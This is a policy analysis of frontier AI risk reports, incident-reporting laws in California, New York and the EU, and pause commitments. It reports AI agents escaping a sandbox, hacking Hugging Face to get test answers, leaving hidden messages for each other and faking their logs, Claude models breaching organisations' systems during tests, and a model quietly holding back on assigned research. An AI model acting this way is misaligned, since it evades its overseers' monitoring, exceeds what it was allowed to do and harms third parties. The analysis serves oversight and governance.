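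The estimated risk depends heavily on the assumption that models cannot hide misalignment. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the chance of pervasive misalignment is 1 in 1,000 if models cannot hide it and 1 in 20 if they can. Someone who is 90 per cent sure that they cannot should put the overall chance at 0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.05, or about 0.6 per cent. That is about six times the figure for someone who has no doubt, and most of it comes from the case in which models can hide misalignment.

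The same report includes reasons for doubt. The models may have recognised that they were being tested. Anthropic also disclosed that it had accidentally let the models' written reasoning influence their rewards in an estimated 5.1 per cent of training episodes for Mythos Preview and 2.7 per cent for Mythos 5. A model rewarded partly for how its reasoning looks may learn to leave out the incriminating parts. Anthropic believes the error substantially damaged its ability to monitor Mythos Preview by reading the model's reasoning, though it found no sign that the reasoning had become less faithful.

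### How Anthropic expects to catch a misaligned model

Anthropic also relies on monitoring inside the company. It argues that a model would probably have to try something harmful many times before it caused a catastrophe. Monitors could see many of these attempts and would probably detect at least one, and staff could then prevent the harm.

If the chance of detecting a single attempt is *p* and the attempts are independent, the chance of detecting at least one in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. One of Anthropic's monitors reads a quarter of the potentially consequential actions by its most common coding agents. If it flagged every harmful action it read, it would have about a 94 per cent chance of catching at least one of ten independent attempts.

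A real system will do worse than the one in this example. Anthropic filters out false alarms so that staff read only about 50 cases a week. The filter cuts false alarms by a factor of about 185, but in two sets of results it also removed most of the genuine ones. If it removed half of the genuine alarms, the detection rate in the example would fall to about 74 per cent. Other monitors would then raise the rate.

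The harder problem is that the chances of catching each attempt may not be independent. Anthropic concedes that a sufficiently aware model could predict some of the gaps in its monitoring, and that there are simple ways to turn it off. A model that acted only in the gaps could make a thousand attempts without being caught. When Anthropic asked its models to guess the main weaknesses, they didn't name these. That is mildly reassuring, but a model that meant to exploit a weakness would have good reason not to name it.

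Two episodes from 2026 also count against the claim that someone would notice. Anthropic asked Claude to invent new kinds of training data that would make a model misaligned, for a controlled experiment. Claude improved existing methods but avoided inventing new ones, and staff found out three days later, when someone read its notebook. In separate cybersecurity tests, Claude models broke into real organisations' systems. Anthropic discovered these incidents only when events at OpenAI prompted a review.

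Anthropic thought its arguments probably still supported rating misalignment risk "very low", but it chose "low" because of its uncertainty and the recent cybersecurity incidents. thezvi would lean towards "medium" and knows of no strict definition of any of these ratings. Without one, an outsider can't show that Anthropic's rating is wrong.

Numerical estimates would make disagreement more precise, though not necessarily smaller. For new kinds of biological weapon, Anthropic estimates a 1 to 10 per cent chance that a given group will attempt to build one. It gives each attempt a 1 to 10 per cent chance of success, and a successful weapon a 5 to 20 per cent chance of use within a decade. When the three ranges are multiplied together, the highest result is 400 times the lowest. But a critic can say which factor is too low. For example, thezvi argues that accidental release makes the last range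 too low.

### What a reader outside the company can check

Careful outsiders can check the reasoning in a risk report. For example, thezvi noticed that Anthropic rated the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment as "low", which makes an overall rating of "very low" hard to defend whatever the rest of the chapter shows. Outsiders can also compare successive reports and run their own tests on the models Anthropic sells.

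Ordinary readers can't test Model 2, read the monitoring logs, find out how many harmful actions the monitors missed or judge what a redacted passage would have changed. When METR reviewed part of the February report, it had access to five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version and received answers to more than two dozen questions, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. Ordinary readers don't have those passages or answers. The Trust could have requested an outside review of the August report, but it had not done so when the report came out.

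The most serious limit is that Anthropic may be wrong about its own safeguards. In February it rated the risk from known kinds of chemical and biological weapons as "very low", partly because classifiers were supposed to block dangerous answers. But The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reported that those classifiers did not run on traffic from outside contractors who rated the models' answers from May 2025 until April 2026. The traffic was exempt because it was labelled as internal use. It included 133 million exchanges, involving about 50,000 people.

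In August Anthropic disclosed the gap and retroactively changed the February rating to "low". Nothing suggests that it had misled anyone deliberately, but even careful readers could not have found the error in February, because the company itself believed that the filters were on. The Next Web considered this the most serious disclosure in the report and noted that most coverage had focused on the misalignment rating.

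The disclosure also came about four months after the gap closed. Anthropic's policy allows this delay, since the company generally reports departures from its described safeguards in the next Risk Report. Faster notice would require a separate deadline for failures of this size, counted from the day the company discovers them.

The justification for proceeding is the hardest part of a risk report for readers to check. Anthropic argues that the benefits of its work outweigh the risks, and cites its safety research, its support for some state laws and its delay in making Mythos Preview widely available. It also acknowledges that it speeds up AI development elsewhere, for instance because others copy its models and its success attracts investment. These benefits and risks can't be measured in a common unit, and Anthropic would have to change its business if it concluded that the risks were greater.

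### The Frontier Safety Roadmap

Risk Reports are mostly retrospective. Anthropic publishes its plans in a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which lists goals in security, alignment, safeguards and policy. One goal is to launch ambitious security projects that might protect its models against the best-resourced attackers. Another is to keep central logs of all critical AI development work and use AI to search them for threats, including suspicious behaviour by staff.

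Anthropic calls these "public goals" against which it will grade its own progress, and says explicitly that they are not hard commitments. It says the goals should be ambitious but achievable, and should force different parts of the company to cooperate on work that can conflict with commercial priorities. The label also gives the company less reason to choose easy goals, since missing one is not a breach.

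Anthropic may change a goal, but it promises to try not to lower one merely because it fell short. The next Risk Report must discuss any changes or failures. According to Williams and Freund, the company accepts that falling short would "reflect poorly" on it, and that is the only penalty. They suggest that Anthropic could have promised a minimum staff or budget for the goals. Such a promise would be easier to keep and to check than a promise of results.

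The jailbreak goal that Anthropic completed in October 2026 required the company to outdo only the participants in its bug bounty programme. Anthropic chose this comparison and judged the result itself. In August, thezvi had concluded from the Risk Report that the British government's AI Security Institute was much better at finding new jailbreaks than Anthropic's other sources. Under that wording, Anthropic could meet its goal and still be behind the best outside testers.

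### What other developers publish

OpenAI, Meta and xAI publish safety information mainly for individual models, and the documents differ in how far they synthesize the evidence. Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment* compared how several of these documents address the risk of losing control of a model. It focused on misalignment that spreads between copies of a model during use, which tests before release could miss.

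- xAI's model card for Grok 4.1 does not discuss this kind of spread.
- OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 doesn't discuss it either, but gives substantially more evidence relevant to loss of control, for example about monitoring.
- Meta's Safety & Preparedness Report for Muse Spark also omits it, but does combine its evidence into an overall assessment of the risk of losing control. Redwood considered this notably better than the other two.
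- Anthropic's report on Mythos discusses the spread directly, and Redwood largely agreed with the analysis.

The most useful part of a risk report is its statement of overall risk. Meta's report includes one despite covering a single model, so developers don't need Anthropic's format to provide it. OpenAI's card contains more evidence but no conclusion about overall risk.

Redwood also criticised Anthropic's report because its later sections on overall risk did not refer back to its analysis of how misalignment could spread. This weakness is worth looking for in any long risk report, because a developer can discuss a danger at length and then leave it out of the rating that most people will read.

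OpenAI also explains some individual decisions at length, as it did when it declared that Astra had reached the Critical threshold. These explanations can be more timely than a Risk Report. But OpenAI chooses which decisions to explain, whereas Anthropic has committed to publishing on a schedule, even when the findings are unfavorable.

### Whether publication creates pressure

The case for voluntary reports is that developers behave better when others can see what they are doing. The most obvious reason is concern for their reputation, and one response to the August report suggests that candour can improve it. thezvi was at first sceptical of Risk Reports, but reading about a series of embarrassing failures left him with a moderately better opinion of Anthropic, because he had expected mistakes at least as bad and had not expected the company to disclose them all. A developer that anticipates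 this reaction has some reason to be honest. But thezvi made his opinion conditional on Anthropic not having left out the worst cases, which he had no way of checking.

Employees can more easily notice omissions, because some see the full text and most others see a version with few redactions. They can report suspected breaches of the policy anonymously, and Anthropic promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop them from raising safety concerns in public. These protections make it harder for the company to publish claims that its own researchers know to be false. The protections help less when the researchers are also mistaken, as they apparently were about the contractors' filters.

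Disclosure can also prompt specific questions from officials. After Anthropic announced that its models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests, Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, demanded more information. His office then sent a follow-up letter listing questions that the company had not fully answered, including whether it could now confirm that the three incidents it had found in a review of 141,006 test runs were the only ones. The letter concerned the announcement, not the Risk Report, but a Risk Report can prompt questions in the same way. The need for a second request also shows that disclosure does not guarantee full answers.

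Critics reply that a company assessing its own models can report a high risk and carry on. Anthropic's policy expressly allows this. If the company concluded that its models were dangerous, it could argue that competitors' models made the danger unavoidable, get approval from the board and the Trust, and proceed. Williams and Freund doubt that such a report would provoke the same reaction as a broken promise to pause. That seems right, because a broken promise is easier to explain and criticize than a long report with a reasoned conclusion.

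The freedom to proceed may nevertheless make the reports more truthful. A higher rating has much milder consequences for Anthropic than declaring a threshold crossed could have had under its old policy, so the company has less reason to avoid one. Anthropic did raise its misalignment rating in August, and Axios reported that the company was not slowing development broadly. This is consistent with more truthful reporting, but also with reports that have little effect on development. No Risk Report has yet rated a threat above "low", so the reports have not been tested in a case where Anthropic believes its models are seriously dangerous.

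A report that rates a risk as low can still postpone a difficult decision. Anthropic wrote that it believed it should be possible to mitigate the danger of a model hiding flaws in code for its successors to exploit, and that it would invest the necessary resources "if required". thezvi asked instead for an if-then commitment that stated when the work would be required and what it would involve. A drafter could write one by attaching a duty to the rating, such as a rule that "medium" risk requires the board's approval before the company trains a more capable model. But the company would then have a reason to keep rating the risk "low", and it could do so as long as nobody has defined the word.

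## Reports the law requires

Anthropic decides what its Risk Reports cover and could stop publishing them, but laws in California, New York and the European Union make some reporting mandatory for developers. They require routine reports when a developer releases a model or a set period ends, and incident reports when something has gone wrong.

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amendment to it on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a note by the law firm Wiley. The amendment brought the act close to California's SB 53, and much of the wording is now identical.

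The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises them. The Act states this duty only briefly, and *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) adds the details. The code is voluntary, but developers that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the Act.

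### The three regimes side by side

| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act as amended | EU: AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | Duties from August 2025, enforcement from August 2026 |
| Companies in scope | Developers of models that take more than 10^26 operations to train; some duties apply only above $500 million in annual revenue | The same, but only for models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes above 10^25 operations |
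| Routine reports | Public transparency report with each new model; summary of internal-use risk assessments, normally every three months | The same, plus a disclosure statement on ownership and contacts at least every two years | Model Report to the AI Office before release |
| Reportable incident | Any of four listed events | The same four | An event that leads to serious harm of a listed kind |
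| Deadline | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours from a determination or a reasonable belief; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 2 to 15 days, depending on severity |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services; an appropriate authority for 24-hour notices | A new office in the Department of Financial Services; an appropriate authority for 24-hour notices | AI Office |
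| What the public sees | Transparency reports; incidents only through an anonymised annual report to elected officials | The same, with annual reports from January 2028 | Summaries of Model Reports where necessary; no incident reports |

California requires every frontier developer to publish a transparency report with basic facts about a new model, such as its release date, its intended uses and any restrictions on them. A large developer must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, the role of outside evaluators and the other steps it took under its framework. A system card that contains all this meets the requirement.

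The duty to publish begins when a developer makes a model available to a third party. A model that stays inside the company needs no public report, however capable it is, so Anthropic's Model 2 would not have needed one.

For models in internal use, both states rely on the confidential summaries. A Californian developer can replace the three-month interval with "another reasonable schedule" by informing the Office of Emergency Services in writing. Under the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, the state's new office must agree to any different schedule. Neither law sets how often or how thoroughly a developer must assess internal use. Developers must summarise "any assessment", so the value of the summaries depends on what each developer's own framework promises.

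In both states, all frontier developers must report incidents, even those with too little revenue to need a published framework. But only large developers face a penalty under these laws for failing to report. New York's law is narrower geographically. Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) notes that California's SB 53 has no equivalent limit and that its drafters explicitly framed it to reach beyond the state's borders.

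California's incident reports can be very short. The state's form must ask for the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened and whether it involved internal use. The EU code calls for far more. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) lists a timeline, the harm, the people affected, the chain of events, the model's part in it, the corrective actions and a root cause analysis. The developer must then send an update every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. In California and New York, a developer that learns more after its first report "may" amend it.

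### The events that count

SB 53 counts four kinds of event as a critical safety incident, according to the copy of the statute in AGORA:

- "Unauthorized access to, modification of, or exfiltration of, the model weights" of a frontier model, if it "results in death or bodily injury".
- "Harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk".
- "Loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury".
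- A model's use of "deceptive techniques against the frontier developer to subvert the controls or monitoring" that the developer has in place. The deception must show "materially increased catastrophic risk", and it doesn't count if it happens in a test "designed to elicit this behavior".

The theft of a model's weights is reportable as a theft only if it hurts someone, however dangerous the model is. The same is true of a loss of control. Only the clause on deception covers an event that has harmed nobody, and it has two further conditions that a developer can dispute.

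Summaries of the law can mislead on these points. For example, *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026), a client alert published in National Law Review, opens with a list that applies the 24-hour deadline if an incident "involves death or serious bodily injury". The statute applies that deadline when an incident poses an *imminent risk* of death or serious physical injury. A developer therefore has 15 days if a model has caused a death and the danger has passed, but 24 hours if nobody has been hurt and someone soon may be. The alert gives the correct rule further down, but its summary of the deception clause leaves out both conditions.

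The statute does not make clear whether urgent cases require one report or two. In these cases, the developer must notify an appropriate authority, such as the police or a public safety agency, within 24 hours. The 15-day duty is "subject to" this rule, which could mean either that the 24-hour notice replaces the later report or that both are required. A drafter who wants the specialist office to hear about the worst incidents should explicitly require both.

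The EU's definition works differently. Under the AI Act, a serious incident is an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of several results:

- a person's death or serious harm to a person's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment.

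This covers more kinds of harm than California's list, and the harm doesn't have to be close to catastrophic. It has no clause on deception, so a model that deceived its developer with no further consequence would probably not qualify.

It is also vague about how serious an incident must be before it has to be reported. Latham & Watkins, a law firm, lists the criteria for reporting serious incidents among the questions the code leaves open. Draft guidance from the European Commission (2025) explains the separate reporting duty for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in hiring, but expressly excludes the duty on general-purpose models.

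### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with the filters that normally stop them from attacking computer systems switched off. According to OpenAI's account in KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, the models were in a sandbox, an isolated environment whose only route to the internet was an internal service that fetched software packages. They found an unknown flaw in that service, gained higher privileges and moved from machine to machine until they reached one with internet access. They then inferred that Hugging Face might be storing the answers to the test and broke into its systems, partly with stolen credentials. No injuries are known.

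The dates of the attack and of OpenAI's finding, which matter for the legal analysis, come from the company's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

- 11 to 13 July: OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and shut it down without knowing who was responsible.
- 16 July: Hugging Face disclosed the attack and described more than 17,000 automated actions within hours.
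- 20 July: OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out, and announced this within days.
- 26 August: OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research published full reports. About 1,200 agents had found a shared message board, and about 700 of them had joined the attack.

**California.** Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told a state hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. He is clearly right about three of the four kinds of reportable event. The models escaped OpenAI's control but injured nobody, there is no sign that anyone stole model weights, and the known damage is far below a billion dollars.

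It is less clear whether the clause on deception applies. KQED reported that the law expressly excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running, but the statute excludes only an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", meaning deceiving the developer to get round its controls. OpenAI had designed its test to elicit hacking. A better example of the exclusion is a test in April, in which a researcher challenged an early version of Anthropic's Mythos to break out of an isolated system and send a message. But Mythos went further than asked and reached the wider internet, and it is unclear from the statute whether the exclusion still covers a model that goes beyond its task.

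METR found that OpenAI's agents had left secret messages for each other and faked parts of their own activity logs, as Mission Local reported. Faking logs is a clear case of using deception to subvert monitoring, though finding a flaw in a software service is not obviously deception. METR published its findings 16 days after Snow spoke, so his answer may have rested on less evidence. The office later told Mission Local, correctly, that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable", but that statement does not address the faked logs.

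The deception must also demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk. The statute's definition of that risk includes a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and a model's evasion of its developer's control, and both happened here. But the definition also requires a risk of more than 50 people being killed or seriously injured, or of more than a billion dollars in damage. The state could argue that hundreds of agents attacking a company on their own initiative make such harm more likely. OpenAI could reply that these agents were trying to get test answers and did limited damage. No court has interpreted the requirement of materially increased risk. OpenAI had a respectable reason not to file in July, but its case was weaker by the end of August.

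New York's RAISE Act was not yet in force. If it had been, the same four definitions would have raised the same doubt about deception, and OpenAI could also have questioned whether its models were operating "in whole or in part" in New York during the test.

In the European Union, the duty to report already existed in July, but the Commission could not enforce it until 2 August. Herbosch (2026) concludes in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the attack was reportable but that future incidents may not be.

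One main uncertainty is whether the attack caused a harm listed in the Act. It might have caused serious harm to property, or breached data protection rules if the agents took personal data, but when KQED reported on it, it was unclear whether they had. The code sets a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches, so its drafters evidently expected developers to report some of them, but a voluntary code can't widen the Act's definition.

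It is also unclear whether the Act covers a model under test. It exempts research, testing and development before a provider puts a model on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. OpenAI intended a laboratory test, but its agents escaped and reached Hugging Face's systems. One of the models involved was also already public, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. OpenAI would have had a stronger claim to the exemption if only unreleased models had escaped. A drafter can avoid the problem by applying the duty to any incident that reaches a third party's systems, whether or not the model has been released.

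In practice, Commission officials said on 31 July that OpenAI and Anthropic had each told them about their incidents before making them public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. But no rule sets what an informal briefing must contain or requires the company to update it, so the regulator depends on what the company chooses to tell it.

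### What starts the clock

Every ordinary deadline in the three regimes starts when the developer learns something about the incident, not when the incident happens. California's 15 days run from "discovering the critical safety incident". A developer could argue that it hasn't discovered one until it decides that the event meets the definition, and that decision can be slow when the definition includes a phrase such as "materially increased catastrophic risk".

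New York's wording closes much of this gap. The 72 hours run from a determination that an incident has occurred or from when the developer learns "facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that one has, so a company that already has the facts can't gain time by delaying its conclusion. Under the EU code, the reporting period starts when the developer becomes aware of its model's involvement.

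Suppose that the attack on Hugging Face was reportable under all three sets of rules and that OpenAI discovered it on 20 July. New York's three-day deadline would have been 23 July, the EU code's five-day deadline 25 July and California's fifteen-day deadline 4 August. The date of discovery can affect when a report is due much more than the number of days allowed.

For example, an AI agent accessed a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, on 18 June 2026. Its developer learned of the access in August but did not tell the Australian government until 10 September, 84 days after the event. Under a 15-day rule like California's, that notice would have been on time only if the developer discovered the access on or after 26 August. Under New York's 72-hour rule, it would have been late for any discovery date in August. If the 15 days ran from the access itself, notice would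 have been due by 3 July, before the developer knew of it.

If a developer's model breaks into someone else's system, the incident rules in California and New York don't require the developer to tell the system's owner, let alone a foreign government. Data breach laws may require this in some cases, but they generally place the duty on the organisation that suffered the breach. Requiring prompt notice to the victim would often do more immediate good than requiring a report to a state office, since the victim can change its passwords and look for further damage.

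Anthropic's disclosure was late for a different reason. The company announced on 30 July that its models had broken into three organisations' systems during tests. The tests dated back to April (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026), so the earliest incident was at least three months old. The incidents came to light only in the review prompted by events at OpenAI, so Anthropic may have disclosed them within about two weeks of discovery. Under a law with a 15-day deadline, that could count as prompt, although the victims had gone months without an explanation.

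Companies that have disclosed nothing are harder to judge. KQED observed in July that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers to have publicly disclosed containment failures, and that the silence of Google DeepMind, Meta and others did not mean they had had none. Meta has since disclosed an incident. A late disclosure by Google would raise the same question as Anthropic's did, whether the company took months to find the incident or found it and waited. Readers can't tell which from an announcement that omits the date of discovery.

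California's form has the same weakness. The statute requires the form to cover when the incident happened, but not when the developer discovered it. Unless the Office of Emergency Services adds a question about discovery, a report on its own won't show whether the developer met the deadline. Adding one would take almost no work. A question about when an automated monitor first flagged the activity would also help, because neither state's law makes clear whether a company "discovers" an incident when its software raises an alarm or when an employee reads it.

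A reporting duty that begins with discovery also gives developers a reason to monitor less carefully. OpenAI detected irregular activity as early as May, according to Mission Local. But NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reported that the company later admitted it had not monitored its agents in ways its own researchers considered important. New York's "reasonable belief" test does not solve this problem, since a company must still learn some facts before the reporting period begins.

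The remedy is to require developers to monitor their models. In August OpenAI itself asked California to amend SB 53 (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). The company's statement, which appears in Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, proposed compulsory monitoring of models under training or evaluation for conduct that could bypass a third party's security and compromise its confidential information. That description fits the attack on Hugging Face almost exactly. But monitoring helps the state only if the developer must also report what it finds, so the amendment would need to widen the definition of a reportable incident.

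### Which reports have become public

No incident report to California appears to have become public by early December 2026, and neither does the text of any serious-incident report to the EU. In California, SB 53 exempts developers' incident reports and internal-use summaries from the public records law, and developers and members of the public can submit reports confidentially through a Cal OES portal.

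An outsider therefore can't distinguish a developer that had no incidents from one that reported them in confidence or one that ignored the law. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the State Assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". This may be partly because there was little to report. She also said it was "no secret" that no frontier company met the thresholds for an incident report when the law passed.

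From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must produce an annual report on the incidents it has reviewed, which will provide the first official figures. The report will contain only anonymised, aggregated information, which leaves little detail when so few companies are in scope. Even a total would be useful, because a total of zero after a year of break-ins by AI agents would show that the definition of an incident was too narrow or that developers were not complying.

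In the EU, the public at least knows that one report exists. ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI* (2026) reported on 7 September that the Commission had received an incident report from OpenAI about DseWiki, a collaborative website for German developers. Four researchers had found that agents identifying themselves as OpenAI systems used the site as a message board between 11 May and 2 July. The researchers counted 14,666 edits to 4,584 pages by 3,103 agents. Some of the agents also tried to exploit security flaws in the site.

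The Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, declined to say when the report had arrived. Without that date, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI reported the incident on its own initiative or only after journalists had connected the company to it. Hennis (2026) argues in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* that the AI Act may not have required the report.

The Commission confirmed that OpenAI had not submitted a formal report on another incident, known as "RubyGems", though the AI Office knew about it and was in contact with the company, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. Euractiv also noted that the Act is not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be to trigger the duty to report. OpenAI may have had good reasons to treat the two cases differently. But when the threshold is unclear and the reports are secret, a developer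 can in effect set its own reporting standard, and other developers can't learn from its decisions.

The most detailed public accounts of the Hugging Face attack are voluntary, and they leave out things the law could require a report to cover. METR and Redwood Research could examine only the period from 26 June to 13 July. According to Mission Local, they also agreed, at OpenAI's request, not to investigate the extent of OpenAI's security failures or how well the company had investigated and fixed the problem. A full report under the EU code would have to cover the root cause and the corrective actions. However, the voluntary reports have the large advantage that anyone can read them.

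### What a regulator can do with a report

The Office of Emergency Services must review developers' incident reports and may review those from the public. Hugging Face could have submitted a report as a member of the public. The office or the Attorney General may pass a developer's report to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, but must "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security. SB 53's reporting provisions don't empower the office to demand more information, inspect the developer's records or order it to change anything.

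The California Attorney General, Rob Bonta, does have such authority, and he has used it without relying on an incident report. His office announced an investigation of the Hugging Face attack in September and sued OpenAI on 16 November. The suit alleges violations of the state's Unfair Competition Law (Lecher, 2026, *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack*) and includes a claim of public nuisance. OpenAI has responded that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified.

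According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. NPR reports that this is more than the company has disclosed publicly or outside researchers have found. The claim comes from one side of a lawsuit, and the state has not published the details. SB 53 requires developers to report a loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury, so a developer could lose control of its agents 80 times without causing either and owe the state no report under that clause. Bonta learned the number by asking questions in an investigation that he accuses OpenAI of obstructing.

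The EU's AI Office can send a developer a legally binding request for documents and other information, and if the answers are insufficient, it can evaluate the model itself, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. The office sent its first formal requests on 29 August 2026. Some concerned the safety and security of models, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. The Commission has not named the companies that received those requests, and their answers are not public.

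By mid-October the office was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over their agents' attacks (Euronews, *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026). Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) reported that lawyers disputed the Act's reach. Even a brief or arguably unnecessary incident report in the EU can thus lead to questions that the developer must answer. This makes the reports more valuable to the regulator, but it also gives developers a reason not to file in doubtful cases.

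To reduce that reluctance, the Commission has made clear that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, which adds that it remains to be seen whether this principle will hold in practice. Drafters could make it more reliable by barring regulators from using a prompt and accurate report as evidence in a penalty case, while still letting them investigate the incident by other means.

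Both states have also prepared for a future federal law. Each can designate a federal reporting rule that is at least as strict as its own, and a developer that follows the federal rule will then satisfy the state's. New York would still require copies of the reports. California's statute has no such requirement, so the state could be unaware of incidents if federal agencies did not share the reports they received.

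The governor's office has defended SB 53 by saying it was "designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". The statute provides for this only in part. From January 2027, the Department of Technology must recommend changes to the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. It does not have to do so for a critical safety incident, the definition that the events of 2026 called into question.

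There is pressure to change the definition. Ziosi and colleagues (2026) write in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out the law, that California will need to ensure that government receives enough information on serious incidents. Varona (2026) reports in *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework* that on 18 November the state published its own recommendations for new legislation, which include continuing oversight of developers and ways to respond to emergencies. Any change to the definition would have to pass the legislature.

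New York may be able to move faster, because its new office can adopt rules to implement the RAISE Act and may consider additional reporting requirements that would improve safety and transparency. The office could try to require reports of break-ins and escapes that injure nobody, without waiting for lawmakers to rewrite the definition. A developer might challenge such a rule in court, because the legislature chose a narrower list of incidents.

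## Promising to pause

A developer can publish or file every report described so far and still keep training or deploying a dangerous model. A pause commitment is meant to prevent this by having the developer promise to stop training or deploying a model until stated safeguards exist. Few promises in a safety framework are as hard to keep, because competitors can use each month of a pause to catch up or pull ahead. The wording therefore has to leave little room for interpretation, since the company may have strong reasons to read it loosely.

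### What the promise must state

Outsiders can tell whether a developer has kept a promise to pause only if the text settles five points:

- The trigger. A named ability or test result leaves less room for argument than "unacceptable risk".
- The activity stopped. A company can train a model, use it internally, release it or go on selling it to existing customers. "Pausing development" could mean halting one training run while ten others continue.
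- The decision-maker. Someone has to declare the pause, and someone may have the power to overrule that person.
- The restart condition. Without one, the company can end the pause on the day it becomes inconvenient. It may also hesitate to begin a pause that has no visible end.
- The exceptions. The text should say who may use an exception, on what evidence, and what they must then tell the public.

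"We will pause if the risks become unacceptable" does not properly specify what would trigger a pause, what would stop, who would decide, when the pause would end, or what exceptions would be allowed. A usable promise would set terms that can be checked. In a hypothetical example, a company might commit to stop every training run meant to produce a more capable model, and use its existing model only for safety tests, if outside testers cannot rule out a specified ability within 30 days. The board would declare the pause and could end it only after the testers confirmed in writing that specified safeguards worked. The board could make exceptions but would have to publish each one within three days.

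### How the actual texts compare

| Text | Trigger | Activity stopped | Who decides | Restart condition | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | Risks that a company can't keep below its own thresholds | Developing or deploying the model | Each company | Not stated | None stated |
| Anthropic 1.0, 2023 | A warning-sign test, if the next level's safeguards are not ready | Training and deployment | Only partly stated | The next level is defined and its security measures are in place, or the alarm proves false | "Extreme emergency" |
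| Anthropic 2.2, 2025 | A model needs level 3 safeguards that the company lacks | Deploying that model if interim measures fail; training equally capable ones | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | The missing standard is met | A competitor without equivalent safeguards |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | A model reaches "Critical" before the company has set a standard of safeguards for that level | Further development | Company leadership, advised by an internal safety group | The company has specified the safeguards | A competitor without comparable safeguards |
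| Google DeepMind, 2025 | A model reaches an alert threshold and available safeguards may not be enough | Deployment or further development, as one possible response | An "appropriate governance function" | Adequate safeguards | May depend on what other developers do |
| Anthropic 3.0 to 3.4, 2026 | A highly capable model, combined with either a clear lead or competitors with strong safeguards | Development and deployment "as needed" | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | A strong safety argument or safeguards that match competitors', or the loss of the lead | No duty to delay outside these two cases |

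The Seoul pledge is the broadest, and it makes no exception for competitors. But each company sets the thresholds that would trigger it, and the pledge doesn't specify how a pause would end. Google DeepMind's text is the weakest on what must stop. Its response to an alert *may* include a hold on development, so a company could comply with the text without ever pausing.

The first version of Anthropic's policy comes closest to a working procedure. The company would test a model during training each time its "effective compute", which combines computing power with improvements in training methods, had grown fourfold. The tests were supposed to give a warning while the model's effective compute was still a sixth of the dangerous level.

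The sixfold safety margin was larger than the fourfold growth in effective compute allowed between tests, so that a model would not become dangerous before its next test. If danger begins at 600 units of effective compute, for example, the warning comes at 100. A model at 99 units passes, but it can grow to at most 396 units before the next test, which would detect the problem before the model reached 600. The scheme depended on the test being set at the right level. Version 2.0 dropped the fixed margin.

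If a test gave a warning, version 1.0 set out what would follow:

1. If the security measures for the next level were ready, Anthropic would activate them and continue training.
2. If they were not, it would pause training and investigate whether the test had been too cautious.
3. If the alarm was false, it would write new tests and update the policy before continuing.
4. If the model really was close to the next level, training would stay paused until Anthropic had defined that level and put its security measures in place.
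5. If the model had already passed the next level, Anthropic would lock down access to its weights at once, and senior managers would decide whether to delete them.

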